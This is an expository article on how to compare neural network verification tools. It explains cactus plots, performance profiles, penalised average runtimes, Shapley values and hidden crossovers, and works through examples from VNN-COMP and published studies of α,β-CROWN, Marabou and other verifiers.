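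The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the right answer in this example. It treats the 30 unsolved instances with the short limit as dropping out at 100 seconds, when half of all instances are unsolved. The tool solves 8 of the 20 that continue, so the estimated unsolved share falls to 50% × 12/20 = 30%. The estimate is correct only because the two groups are equally hard. Benchmark proposers often give harder instances more time, as with the rewritten networks in Relusplitter, and then the instances that continue poorly represent those that dropped out.

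### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré proposed a related plot that measures each tool against the fastest one on each instance. For tool s on instance p, the performance ratio is

r = (time of tool s on p) / (shortest time of any tool on p),

and an unsolved instance gets a ratio larger than any on the plot. The performance profile gives, for each factor τ, the share of instances on which the tool's ratio is at most τ. At τ = 1 this is the share on which the tool was fastest, possibly tied. At the right-hand end, it is the share it solved at all. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) names this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of these profiles, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) counts them among the most widely adopted tools in continuous optimisation.

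In the eight-instance example, A is fastest on all six instances it solves, so its profile stays at 75%. B is fastest on instances 3 and 7, which A did not solve. On the other five instances it solved, B took 4.5, 6, 8, 11.7 and 20 times as long as A. Its profile starts at 25%, reaches A's at a factor of 11.7 and passes it at 20. Unlike a cactus plot, a profile compares the tools' times on each instance, but it doesn't show those times in seconds. A factor of 10 may mean 10 seconds instead of 1, or 15 minutes instead of 90 seconds.

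Profiles can cross too. Dolan and Moré compared four solvers on a set of optimal control and parameter estimation problems, with a one-hour limit. LOQO was fastest most often, on 61% of the problems, but only SNOPT solved over 90%. MINOS was the best choice for solving 75% as efficiently as possible. Dolan and Moré also show that changing the results on one of n problems moves a profile by at most 1/n at any point, so a single odd result has little effect.

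The time limit still caps the ratios that can appear. If the fastest tool takes 50 seconds on an instance with a 100-second limit, a tool that needs three times as long times out, and its profile is the same as if it could never solve the instance. If the fastest tool takes 1 second, another tool can be up to 100 times slower and still solve the instance within the limit.

A more surprising weakness is that adding a tool can change the order of two others. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, demonstrate this with five problems and three solvers, C, D and E in the table below, where smaller numbers are better. (They use the letters A, B and C.)

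| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

With all three solvers in the comparison, E is within a factor of 2 of the best time on three problems and D on two, so E looks better at that factor. Without C, D is within a factor of 2 of the best time on all five problems, while E is still within it on only three, and D's profile is never below E's. D's and E's own times haven't changed, but C was the fastest on four of the five problems, so removing it changes the best times they are compared with. A cactus plot does not have this weakness, because the number of instances a tool solves within t seconds doesn't depend on the other tools.

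Gould and Scott first noticed the effect in real data from 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them and diag on 34%. A third solver, mi35, had the lowest curve for all factors up to 5 and appeared to be the worst. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was better than diag for all factors up to 10.

They suggest removing the leading solver and redrawing the plot until only two remain. For the thirteen entrants of VNN-COMP 2026, that would take up to eleven extra plots. Someone who cares about only two tools can draw a profile for just that pair.

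## What plots and solved-count tables show and hide

In the eight-instance log, B solves 7 instances and A solves 6 at the 100-second limit, but a table at 50 seconds would have given A 6 and B 5. The plot of N(t) shows this crossover, which neither table shows on its own. It also shows that B won narrowly, since the two would have tied at a limit of 89 seconds.

### Mean times and penalties

Many papers print a mean running time beside the solved count. Over the instances each tool solved, the mean is 2.0 seconds for A and 33.4 for B, but the two tools solved different sets of instances. B's mean includes the 60 and 90 seconds it spent on instances 3 and 7, which A did not solve. If B had also failed to solve those two, its mean would have fallen by about half, to 16.8 seconds, even though it would have solved fewer instances.

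PAR-k, the penalised average running time, avoids this problem by including every instance and charging each unsolved one k times the limit.

| Measure at a 100-second limit | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 7 |
| Mean over the tool's own solved instances | 2.0 s | 33.4 s |
| Mean over the five instances both solved | 1.8 s | 16.8 s |
| PAR-1 | 26.5 s | 41.75 s |
| PAR-2 | 51.5 s | 54.25 s |
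| PAR-10 | 251.5 s | 154.25 s |

A has the better PAR-2 score and B the better PAR-10 score. The order changes at k = 2.22, where A's total, 12 + 200k, equals B's, 234 + 100k.

The choice of k implies a value for each answer. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, consider a user who pays for every second of machine time and earns a fixed amount v for each answer. With a limit of T seconds, and v measured in seconds of machine time, the user's profit is v − t for an answer after t seconds and −T for a timeout. PAR-k ranks tools in the same order as this profit does when v = (k − 1)T. At a 100-second limit, PAR-2 therefore suits a user who values an answer at 100 seconds of machine time, and PAR-10 suits one who values it at 900.

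With PAR-1, v is zero. Graham and colleagues point out that this makes no sense for such a user, who would have no reason to run a verifier.

PAR-k also counts the full 100 seconds for each of A's unknowns, although A stopped after 3 seconds. On the eight instances, A actually ran for 18 seconds and B for 334. If only actual running time counts, B is preferable when one more answer is worth over 316 seconds, compared with 122 seconds under PAR-k.

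Graham and colleagues also note that a tool's penalised average can fall when the limit rises, because fewer runs time out. B's PAR-10 is 198 seconds at a 50-second limit and 154.25 at 100 seconds. A's PAR-10 rises from 126.5 to 251.5, although A solves the same instances in the same times under both limits. PAR values from papers with different limits are therefore not comparable.

Averages also conceal where a lead comes from. *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting* (2020) compares Neuro#, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, with an older one called SharpSAT. The average number of search steps favours Neuro#, but the paper adds cactus plots because the average cannot show whether the lead lies on easy or hard problems. On several problem sets the lead grows steeply with difficulty. On another, Neuro# is ahead almost everywhere except around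 the 100th problem and on the three hardest. (These plots count steps, so they leave out how long a step takes.)

### Scores for an uncertain limit

Graham and colleagues show that the solved count is the right score for a user who knows the time limit and doesn't care when an answer arrives within it. For the many users who don't know their limit so exactly, Graham and colleagues propose weighting each answer by the probability that it arrives before the user has to stop waiting.

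If every limit between 0 and 100 seconds is equally likely, an answer after t seconds is worth 1 − t/100. A scores 5.88 out of 8 and B scores 4.66. These scores are the average heights of the two N(t) curves between 0 and 100 seconds, so B's lead in the last ten seconds has little effect. This scoring always ranks verifiers in the same order as PAR-1, the capped mean. The capped mean is therefore a poor score for a user with a fixed limit who pays by the second, but a reasonable one for a user who has no idea how much of the 100 seconds will be available.

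Graham and colleagues recommend a weight of e^(−t/m) when a user knows only the average limit, m. With m = 100 seconds, A scores 5.88 and B at most 5.57, even if B would have solved instance 5 just after its timeout. With m = 1,000 seconds, A scores 5.99 and B at least 6.77. A is therefore the better tool for a user whose limit averages 100 seconds, and B is better when the average is 1,000 seconds, which is consistent with the curves.

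The choice of weighting matters with real solvers too. When Graham and colleagues rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT competition, every weighting they tried gave a different top three. They also picked the best of 972 settings of the SAT solver minisat under each of four weightings, using running times on 20,118 instances. A setting picked under one weighting could get as little as 63% of the best setting's score under another.

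Unlike the mean running time, scores of this kind can be estimated from runs with a time limit, whatever the tool would do after the limit. A single run that would last for years can dominate the mean, but an answer that late has almost no weight in the score. For the exponential weight with an average limit of ten minutes, Graham and colleagues' theorem implies that 666 runs on randomly drawn instances, each limited to half an hour, are enough for any tool. The estimated score per instance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then within 0.1 of the true one with 95% probability.

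### Identical curves, different instances

A cactus plot sorts each tool's solving times, so tools that solve different instances can have identical curves. The example below compares three invented tools on four instances, with a time limit of 100 seconds.

| Instance | Tool P | Tool Q | Tool R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | Timeout | 5 s |
| 2 | 50 s | Timeout | 50 s |
| 3 | Timeout | 5 s | Timeout |
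| 4 | Timeout | 50 s | Timeout |

All three curves are the same, with one step at 5 seconds and one at 50. Adding R to P would solve no more instances, but adding Q would double the number solved. Even on a single machine, running P for 50 seconds and then Q for 50 would solve all four instances within the original time limit.

Unlike a cactus plot, a scatter plot shows how two tools compare on each instance. Each point is an instance, with one tool's time on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Unsolved runs are plotted at the time limit. For P and R, every point lies on the diagonal or in the corner where both time out, while for P and Q, every point lies on an outer edge. In the eight-instance example, the five instances that both tools solved lie on the side of the diagonal where A is faster, instance 5 lies on the edge where B timed out, and instances 3 and 7 lie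 on the edge where A failed.

A scatter plot compares only two tools, so comparing every pair of the thirteen entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 would take 78 plots. *SAT, MaxSAT, and SMT for QLDPC Distance Computation* (2026) compares many solvers on a problem about quantum error-correcting codes. It pairs its plot of solved counts with a heatmap, a coloured grid that shows the detail for each benchmark.

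Counting the instances that only one tool solves takes even less space. In the eight-instance example, A alone solves one instance and B alone solves two. A paper can also add a curve for the virtual best solver, which uses the best tool on each instance. In the example, it solves six instances within 3 seconds, a seventh at 60 seconds and the eighth at 90. The gap between this curve and the best single tool's curve is the most that choosing a tool for each instance could gain.

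No one can always choose the best verifier for each instance in advance, but simple combinations may do nearly as well. If A runs first and B starts only when A returns unknown, the pair solves all eight instances in 168 seconds of machine time, and no instance takes longer than 93 seconds. B alone takes 334 seconds to solve seven.

### How far real verifiers complement each other

König and colleagues measured this on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They tested each network's local robustness on 100 images at nine values of ε, with 0.012 as the main one. Five of the eight verifiers ran on one processor core with 3 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used a GPU. Each run had a limit of 3,600 seconds. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

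Besides solved counts, the study reports marginal contributions and Shapley values. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. This can undervalue good tools: P and R from the example above would each get zero because they solve the same instances, even though a user needs one of them.

König and colleagues compute the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, by adding tools to a collection one at a time, counting the new instances each tool solves, and averaging over every possible order. For solved counts, a simpler method gives the same result: split one point for each solved instance equally among the tools that solve it. P and R then get 1 each, and Q gets 2. In the eight-instance example, A gets 3.5 and B gets 4.5.

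The table shows the five processor-based tools on 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, at ε = 0.012.

| Verifier | Solved | Solved by this tool alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 |

VeriNet solved five times as many instances as BaBSB, but BaBSB solved more instances that no other tool solved. Of the 1,913 instances solved by at least one of the five tools, only 42 were solved by all five, and none of those 42 were on the CIFAR networks.

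Some failures have little to do with search methods or time limits. Neurify accepts images only in certain formats, which explains most of its failures on MNIST. On CIFAR, most failures of the CPU-based tools were errors, many of which occurred because the tool could not handle the network's structure. nnenum ran out of memory on many MNIST instances, but it mostly timed out when given ten times as much, so the memory limit alone does not explain most of those failures.

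König and colleagues calculated that running two tools for 1,800 seconds each could solve more instances than running either one for the usual hour. On CIFAR, Neurify and VeriNet together would solve 963 instances, while Neurify alone solved 915 and VeriNet 841 in the full hour. On MNIST the gain was small, from 1,799 for VeriNet alone to 1,817 for VeriNet with nnenum.

The study's plots also show a crossover that its tables hide. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, the GPU tool MN-BaB is ahead at first, but β-CROWN eventually solves more instances, 2,247 to 2,103. The tables give mean running times of 96 seconds for β-CROWN and 325 for MN-BaB, so a reader would think β-CROWN was faster throughout. (In a later version of the study, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) calls β-CROWN "αβ-CROWN".)

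These means cover the 2,308 instances that at least one GPU tool solved, and they count each timeout as 3,600 seconds. β-CROWN failed on 61 of those instances, which account for 95 seconds of its 96-second mean, so the mean depends almost entirely on the solved count. The mean still gives a rough estimate of when the crossover happened. The instances β-CROWN solved took at most about 3,100 seconds in total, so at most about 100 of them took over 30 seconds each. β-CROWN therefore solved at least 2,140 instances within 30 seconds each, more than MN-BaB solved with an hour for each.

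König and colleagues also compare all eight tools at equal cost. By their calculation, cloud machines with a GPU cost 46.9 times as much per hour as those without, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit by that factor, to about 77 seconds. With the shorter limit, β-CROWN lost only two of the 2,247 instances it had solved. The Shapley values printed for this comparison should be treated with caution, because VeriNet's 3% share is too low. VeriNet solved 1,799 instances and should get at least an eighth of a point for each, which gives it at least 225 points, or 9% of any possible total.

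König and colleagues also reanalysed VNN-COMP 2022, where they found that the GPU tools complemented each other much less and β-CROWN nearly dominated the others. They attribute the difference mostly to the variety of networks, since the competition had 17 for local robustness and their own study had 79. The settings may matter too, because they used the tools' defaults, while competition entrants tune their tools to the benchmarks. Even in the competition, one group of image classifiers had 36 instances that only the CPU-based Marabou solved and 15 that only β-CROWN solved, although β-CROWN led 312 to 122 overall.

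### Pooled benchmarks

Pooling several benchmarks in one plot can make crossovers disappear. Suppose tools F and G run on two benchmarks of 50 instances each.

| | F at 10 s | G at 10 s | F at 1,000 s | G at 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Benchmark 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Pooled | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Each benchmark has a clear crossover, but the pooled counts are equal at both time limits. A user with only one kind of network could gain or lose ten instances through the choice of tool, but a reader of the pooled plot might conclude that the choice hardly matters.

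Large benchmarks also dominate pooled curves, such as those Ladner and colleagues publish for VNN-COMP 2026. Of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,080 come from safeNLP, whose two networks each have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Almost a third of a pooled curve for that track therefore reflects how tools handle two very small networks within 20 seconds. The official score avoids this problem by giving each benchmark equal weight.

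The same thing can happen within a benchmark when ε varies. In König and colleagues' MNIST experiments, Marabou trails most of the other processor-based tools by a wide margin at small ε and matches or beats them at large ε. Across all nine values of ε, it solved 9,457 instances to VeriNet's 15,800 and looks like a distant third. But it was the only tool to solve 784 of these instances, almost twice as many as VeriNet alone solved.

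### Proofs and counterexamples

A solved count weights proofs and counterexamples equally, although many users need one more than the other. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT solved more instances than NeuralSAT because it found more counterexamples.

| | Proved | Falsified | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

For someone who wants to certify networks, NeuralSAT's 53 extra proofs may matter more than PyRAT's lead of 42 in total instances solved. PyRAT's lead in counterexamples is also uncertain. Ladner and colleagues list 94 NeuralSAT results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, without separating the two. If all 94 were real counterexamples that NeuralSAT failed to write out properly, it would have falsified 1,092 instances, one fewer than PyRAT.

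On König and colleagues' CIFAR networks with ReLUs, the GPU tools solved 2,364 instances between them, 2,262 of them by finding counterexamples, so the solved counts mostly measure how well a tool finds counterexamples. MN-BaB solved about 90% as many instances as β-CROWN, but in the study's separate count of proofs, MN-BaB had only 16 and β-CROWN had 61.

Separate plots for instances with and without a solution can also reveal opposite rankings. *Matrix Multiplication* (2023) tests programs that check a type of combinatorial puzzle used in designing fast multiplication algorithms. A checker built on the optimiser Gurobi was about ten times slower than the SAT solvers when a solution existed. On instances without a solution, which correspond to proofs in network verification, it was slower on the small ones but much better on the large ones, where the SAT solvers timed out. In a combined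 plot, the winner would have depended on how many instances of each type the researchers included.

### Axes that hide a crossover

In the original cactus layout, with time on the vertical axis, the curves of A and B from the eight-instance example never cross, because B's stays higher. To find the time limit at which B overtakes A in instances solved, a reader has to imagine a horizontal line at each limit and check which curve extends farther right below it. With time on the horizontal axis, B's curve visibly rises above A's at that limit.

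The range and scale of the time axis also affect what a plot shows. If the axis stops at 50 seconds, B's lead doesn't appear. If it runs to 3,600 seconds on a linear scale, the whole 100-second experiment fits into the first 3% of the width, and the crossover between MN-BaB and β-CROWN would fall within the first 1%. König and colleagues make that crossover visible by using a logarithmic axis that starts at a hundredth of a second for the GPU tools.

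Tools that solve similar numbers of instances are hard to tell apart on the count axis. α,β-CROWN solved 56 more instances than Vibecheck in the 2026 main track. On a plot 10 centimetres high that covers all 3,373 instances, this gap is less than 2 millimetres, about the width of a thick line. *Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers* (2015) narrows the horizontal scale of one of its plots to separate close curves. Cropping an axis this way helps, but it also makes a small lead look large. If the count axis ran from 2,500 to 3,200, the gap of 56 would take up 8% of the height. The caption should therefore state the cropped range.

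Where curves coincide, the one drawn last covers the other. A and B both have six solved instances between 60 and 90 seconds, and a reader who sees only one line there may think that A's curve has ended. *Matrix Multiplication* warns that one set of points in one of its plots is hard to see because another lies on top of it. Different line styles and small markers help readers distinguish overlapping curves.

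For two tools, plotting the difference between their solved counts is often clearer. In the eight-instance example, A's lead is 6 instances at 3 seconds, 2 at 20, 1 at 35, 0 at 60, and −1 at 90. Each crossover appears where the line passes through zero, and the vertical axis needs to cover only the size of the lead.

### When people want a single number

A single number suits competition organisers, who have to name a winner, and paper authors, who want a result that fits into the abstract. Someone who has to choose a tool quickly may also prefer it to studying many curves. If everyone agreed in advance how to calculate it, the number is hard to dispute, whereas a plot lets each team point to the part where its own tool leads.

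A comparison doesn't have to rest on a single number. Graham and colleagues mention a mixed-integer programming competition that left the decision to a jury of experienced researchers, but a jury's judgement is difficult to reproduce. A table of results at a few time limits is easier to defend.

| Time limit | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 6 | 2 |
| 30 s | 6 | 4 |
| 60 s | 6 | 6 |
| 100 s | 6 | 7 |

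The last row can still determine the official winner. The other rows show that B's win depends on a long limit, and experimenters can compute them from the existing runs unless the tools adapt to the limit. Experimenters should choose the limits before seeing the results, perhaps a thirtieth, a tenth and a third of the full limit. They should also add the number of proofs in brackets if users care mainly about proofs.

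A table like this can miss a crossover that reverses between two rows, as with the invented tool that switched methods. Publishing the running time of every run along with the table lets readers check any time limit.

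## Fast bounds against tight bounds in published experiments

β-CROWN's curve overtakes MN-BaB's in König and colleagues' experiments, but the plot cannot explain why, because the two tools differ in much more than their bounds. The cause of a crossover is easier to identify when researchers change only the bounding method inside one tool, as recent papers have done with α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

### Clipping in α,β-CROWN

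A bound on a network's output depends on bounds for the neurons in earlier layers. After a split, a verifier could tighten those earlier bounds because each subproblem covers fewer inputs. But recomputing them takes so long that many verifiers calculate them once at the start and reuse them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons where recomputing can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

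They propose two quicker methods that use linear inequalities the verifier already has, such as the condition that a split places on the inputs. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of permitted inputs to fit an inequality, then updates the stored bounds for the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. Complete clipping solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron, which gives the best possible bound under one inequality and an approximation under several.

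In their toy network, x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and two ReLUs have the inputs

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

At first z₂ can reach 5, so its neuron is unstable. Suppose the verifier splits on z₁. In the half where z₁ ≤ 0, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 5/7. Relaxed clipping uses this smaller box and lowers the maximum of z₂ to about −2.7, while complete clipping finds the true maximum, −3. Either value is enough to prove that the second neuron outputs zero throughout this half.

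Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on competition benchmarks that α,β-CROWN handles by splitting the input box. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of trained controllers, and nn4sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes. In the table, complete clipping includes relaxed clipping.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Solved | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
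| lsnc | None | 40 | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 40 | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| lsnc | Complete | 40 | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | None | 138 | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 139 | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 139 | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | None | 194 | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 194 | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| nn4sys | Complete | 194 | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

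On nn4sys, complete clipping needed fewer than half as many subproblems as α,β-CROWN without clipping but took 80% longer to solve the same number of instances. The two may have run on different machines, because Zhou and colleagues mark the results without clipping as coming from the 2024 competition. The comparison between relaxed and complete clipping avoids this problem. Complete clipping is faster overall only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the average time for each.

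| Benchmark | Subproblems fall by a factor of | Time per subproblem rises by a factor of | Total time changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 12.4 | 10.7 | −14% |
| ACAS Xu | 1.7 | 1.9 | +12% |
| nn4sys | 1.07 | 2.6 | +144% |

A table of solved counts would show relaxed and complete clipping tied on all three benchmarks. On nn4sys, relaxed clipping has the lower total time, so it must solve more instances than complete clipping at some shorter time limits. The total times are not enough to determine whether the two curves also cross.

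For ACAS Xu, the paper gives times for the two hardest instances, which it numbers 65 and 73. The time limit was 120 seconds.

| Clipping | Average on the easier instances | Instance 73 | Instance 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 s | 19.2 s | Timeout |
| Relaxed | 1.03 s | 2.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Complete | 1.10 s | 3.6 s | 6.9 s |

If instance 65 is the slowest for both kinds of clipping, complete clipping solves its last instance at 6.9 seconds and relaxed clipping reaches the same count at 7.7 seconds. Between those times, complete clipping leads by one instance, which would be almost invisible on a linear axis that runs to 120 seconds.

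On ACAS Xu, the 281-second total without clipping appears to include the 120-second timeout on instance 65. On the other 138 instances, the totals are about 161 seconds without clipping, 143 with relaxed clipping and 162 with complete clipping. Complete clipping's whole advantage over no clipping therefore comes from instance 65.

Tighter bounds made a much larger difference on two tasks about the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, each with a time limit of three days. On one task, complete clipping finished after 22 hours and relaxed clipping after 58. On the other, complete clipping finished after 29 hours and relaxed clipping timed out. α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out on both. A limit of 20 hours, which most researchers would consider very generous, would have hidden these differences because all three methods would have solved neither task.

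### How many neurons to tighten

A verifier can also apply complete clipping to only some neurons. Zhou and colleagues rank the unstable neurons in each layer by how much tightening their bounds is likely to improve the output bound, then tighten the bounds of the highest-ranked ones. They varied how many neurons were selected on a small image classifier, using 200 images and a limit of 200 seconds per image. The averages cover only solved instances.

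| Neurons tightened per layer | Solved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Tightening every neuron cut the average number of subproblems by more than two thirds, but it nearly doubled the average time and solved one instance fewer than tightening 20 neurons. The differences in solved count are too small to tell which setting is best. Zhou and colleagues write that selecting which neurons to tighten saves up to 19% of the time, but the average time here was no lower than with no tightening.

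The pattern was similar on larger classifiers. Tightening all neurons instead of 20 per layer raised the average time from 24.3 to 36.5 seconds on CIFAR-100 and from 15.1 to 22.7 seconds on TinyImageNet. On lsnc, however, the total time fell steadily as the researchers tightened more neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all. Developers therefore have to tune the number of neurons to tighten for each kind of network.

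The time needed to compute a tight bound also depends on the code. On ACAS Xu instance 65, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, with an average error of only 0.00085. The general-purpose solver Gurobi took 2.50 seconds to solve the same problems exactly, so 48 rounds would have used up the 120-second limit. If an experiment had used Gurobi for this step, its readers might have concluded that tight bounds are too slow for ACAS Xu.

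### Joint bounds in Marabou

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reports an experiment on Marabou that varies only the method for computing the initial bounds. After each split, all versions of the tool use DeepPoly, a fast method that, like CROWN, bounds each neuron separately.

Joint bounds restrict several neurons at once, so they can rule out combinations of values that separate bounds allow. In the paper's small example, the network's output must never be negative, but DeepPoly proves only a lower bound of −0.15. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise this bound to 0.1, which proves the property.

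The number of possible constraints grows quickly with the number of neurons in the group. For one choice of straight lines, two neurons allow 4 combinations, three allow 20, and four allow 72. The proposed method, PMNR, therefore picks only two or three neurons from one layer. For comparison, the researchers built PMNR-ALL, which computes joint bounds for groups of neurons throughout the network.

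All three versions ran on 344 instances with classifiers for handwritten digits. The time limit was 14,100 seconds, or almost four hours, on machines with two processor cores. Each entry gives the number of solved instances and, in brackets, their average time.

| Network | Instances | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
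| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReluSignMax | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReluBilinearSoftmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| LeakyReluSigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

On five of the six networks, PMNR was faster than PMNR-ALL on every instance, so PMNR-ALL never caught up. On LeakyReLU 8×100, PMNR-ALL solved nothing in almost four hours, while PMNR solved 98 instances. PMNR-ALL might do better with days per instance, but these results give no evidence of a time limit at which it would overtake PMNR.

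The order reverses on ReluBilinearSoftmax, where PMNR-ALL solved all 36 instances and PMNR solved 29, but the averages show that PMNR-ALL took the lead late. PMNR's 29 instances took about 1,570 seconds in total, so each took less than half an hour. PMNR-ALL's 36 took about 233,000 seconds in total. Even if the six slowest each ran for the full 14,100 seconds, the other 30 took about 149,000 seconds together, so the slowest of those took at least 4,960. PMNR-ALL therefore needed a time limit of somewhere between 4,960 and 14,100 seconds per instance to solve its 30th and take the lead.

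At a limit of one hour, PMNR would have led by at least three instances. Readers can't see this from the solved counts alone, but the large gap between the two averages strongly suggests that the curves cross.

The ranking of PMNR and DeepPoly also reverses. The paper reports that DeepPoly is faster on the easier instances for every network except LeakyReluSigmoid, because PMNR spends time computing joint bounds that those instances don't need. PMNR's curve later passes DeepPoly's, but the paper does not state at what point.

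For LeakyReLU 8×100, the table limits how late PMNR can have overtaken DeepPoly. PMNR's 98 solved instances took just under 28,900 seconds in total. At most 64 of them can have taken 445 seconds or more, since 65 would exceed that total. PMNR therefore solved at least 34 instances in under 445 seconds each, one more than DeepPoly solved in almost four hours, so it overtook DeepPoly within about the first 3% of the time allowed.

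Picking neurons at random reduced PMNR's solved count from 301 to 273 overall and from 29 to 10 on ReluBilinearSoftmax, where DeepPoly also solved 10. Repeating the initial tightening up to ten times instead of once added only three solved instances and raised the average time from 451 to 619 seconds.

### Earlier experiments

BaBSR and MIPplanet differ in how they search as well as in how they compute bounds, so the bounds alone may not explain the older crossover that Bunel and colleagues found between them.

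*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) presents Active Set, a bounding method that begins with a small set of constraints and adds more as it runs. Its bounds become much tighter if the user allows more computation, though memory also limits how many constraints it can add. A comparison that includes such a method needs to state how long the method spends on each bound, because that setting affects both the tool's speed and the tightness of its bounds.

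*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* then combined joint bounds with branch and bound in MN-BaB. On Oval22, a benchmark of small image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues report 19 solved instances and an average time of 137 seconds for MN-BaB, compared with 20 instances and 29 seconds for β-CROWN. The times are not directly comparable because MN-BaB's figures come from the 2022 competition and β-CROWN's from a newer machine.

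In König and colleagues' comparison, MN-BaB led early and β-CROWN led later, which seems to contradict the usual expectation that fast bounds lead early and tight bounds lead later. But tight bounds can also produce an early lead if they prove many instances before the first split. The extra time they take to compute matters more on instances that still need thousands of subproblems. This may explain MN-BaB's curve, though only an experiment that changed only the bounds could confirm it.

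### Cheap bounds first

Since most benchmarks contain both easy and hard instances, many tools try fast bounds first and use tight ones only if the fast ones fail. SuperSimple does this with its two bounding methods, and PMNR begins with DeepPoly and stops if that is enough for a proof. α,β-CROWN can choose from many methods, and Ladner and colleagues list fast bound propagation, bounds tightened by optimisation, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed integer programming.

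A tool that switches methods may have a flat stretch in its curve after the switch, and the second method's answers are delayed by the time spent on the first. The table shows this for the invented loose and tight tools from the earlier example, whose curves cross at 10 seconds. The combined tool uses loose bounds for 2 seconds and then starts again with tight ones. Each entry is the hardest instance the tool can solve, measured by the number of subproblems that instance needs with loose bounds.

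| Time limit | Loose only | Tight only | Loose for 2 s, then tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 s | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 10 s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,400 |
| 60 s | 60,000 | 360,000 | 336,400 |

The combined tool does well at 1 second and at 60 but is behind both of the others at 5 and 10. It falls behind the loose tool at 2 seconds and stays behind until nearly 14. Switching therefore keeps a tool from doing badly at very short limits and hurts its results little at long ones, but it can make the tool look poor at limits in between. A tool that kept its unresolved subproblems when it switched would lose less.

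Tools can also try a loose bound before the tight one on each subproblem, but this usually saves less. If a search splits every unresolved subproblem in two, a tree with 1,000 final subproblems has 999 others that the tight bounds failed to settle. With tight bounds at 100 milliseconds each, the whole tree takes about 200 seconds. Trying a 1-millisecond loose bound first reduces this to 102 seconds at best, because the tool must still compute tight bounds for those 999. It could save more only by predicting which subproblems it will have to split and skipping their tight bounds.

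Marabou with PMNR instead computes its joint bounds only before the first split, because recomputing them for every subproblem would take too long. As with cuts added at the start of a search, the time spent on these bounds is easier to make up on an instance with a large search tree.
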